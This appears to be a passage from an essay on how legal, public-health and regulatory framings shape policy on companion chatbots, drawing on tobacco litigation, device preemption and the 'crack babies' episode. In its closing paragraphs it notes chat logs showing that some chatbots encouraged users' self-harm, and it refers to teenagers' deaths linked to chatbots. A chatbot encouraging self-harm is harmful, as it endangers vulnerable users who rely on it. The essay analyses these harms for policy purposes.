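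Leaked documents and shocking events also affect policy. The states' investigation of Instagram began soon after a former Facebook employee leaked internal research about teenagers. California passed its companion chatbot law after the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had become national news. The leak and the deaths don't fully explain these responses, because someone still had to present the leak as evidence of deception and the deaths as a reason for safety protocols.

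The cases suggest that a new framing changes policy fastest when someone already has the power to act on it. New powers seldom follow quickly. The FDA, for example, waited 14 years for authority over cigarettes. Historians tend to study campaigns that became famous, so these cases probably understate how often a new framing has no effect.

### Combining the framings

Lawyers can use several framings at once. Florida's complaint against OpenAI alleges deception, defective design and public nuisance. The same internal documents can support all three claims. If a judge dismisses one claim, the others can continue, as K.G.M.'s negligence claim did.

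The framings conflict when a measure adopted under one gives the company a defence under another, as the cigarette warning label did. Premarket approval, the centre of Bernstein's public health proposal, could have the same effect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a balloon catheter that burst in his artery. The US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of the device blocked his claims about its design and labelling, because federal device law displaces state requirements that differ from it. Patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's rules. If Congress required approval for companion chatbots, it could avoid this problem by expressly preserving injury claims.

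A public health account can also make an individual lawsuit harder to win. Epidemiologists look for every cause of a rise in suicide, including loneliness, family conflict and a lack of therapists. A chatbot company's lawyers can point the jury to the same causes as other explanations for one teenager's death.

The FDA and the FTC can each leave a product to the other. Most companion apps fall outside the FDA's remit, and the FTC is not a health agency. Neither has set a safety standard for these apps, though there is no public evidence that either is waiting for the other. The agencies solved a similar problem with non-prescription medicines in 1971 by agreeing that the FTC would take the lead on advertising and the FDA on labels.

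### Who gains from each framing

Companies do best under the education framing, which doesn't require them to change their products, and they may also welcome a federal rule that overrides stricter state rules. The product liability framing brings work to trial lawyers. In December 1998 arbitrators awarded about $8 billion to the private lawyers who had represented Florida, Mississippi and Texas against the tobacco companies. Agencies can gain staff, money and authority when a problem falls within their field.

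Professions also have interests. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the state's ban on AI therapy, which protects patients from untested software and therapists from cheap competition. Campaigners need attention and donations, so they have a reason to emphasise risks to children, which are among the most effective at mobilising the public. Each of these interests is a reason to check the evidence behind a claim, though none makes the claim false.

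Nathanson adds that a movement's goals can drift as professionals take it over. As lawyers became more important in tobacco control, the target shifted from smoking to the industry. Nathanson attributes the decline in smoking mainly to its becoming socially unacceptable, although the evidence on cigarette prices suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Campaigners against chatbot harm could make the same mistake of focusing on the industry instead of the harm if they treated a large payment from OpenAI as a victory without checking whether teenagers were safer.

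### The costs of emergency language

In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common criticism of dramatic warnings, that they distract people from ordinary harms.

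Emergency language can also lead to policies that deter people from seeking help. In the 1980s American doctors and journalists warned of a generation of "crack babies", permanently damaged by their mothers' cocaine use. From 1989 a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, tested some pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The policy stigmatised the women and gave those who most needed care a reason to stay away. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that such tests, without the patient's consent, were unconstitutional searches. That year a review of 36 studies found no convincing evidence that cocaine in the womb harmed young children in ways researchers could separate from the effects of tobacco, alcohol and a poor home environment. A chatbot company that reported every flagged user to the police could similarly drive away people in distress.

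Agencies can also suffer a political backlash. In 1996, after the CDC had funded research on guns as a health risk, Congress barred it from using injury prevention money to promote gun control. Federal funding for research on gun injuries stayed very low for more than 20 years.

People who warn about chatbots can reduce these risks by relying on claims that later studies are unlikely to overturn. The chat logs support the claim that some chatbots encouraged self-harm, but no published study supports the claim that chatbots are causing an epidemic of suicide.
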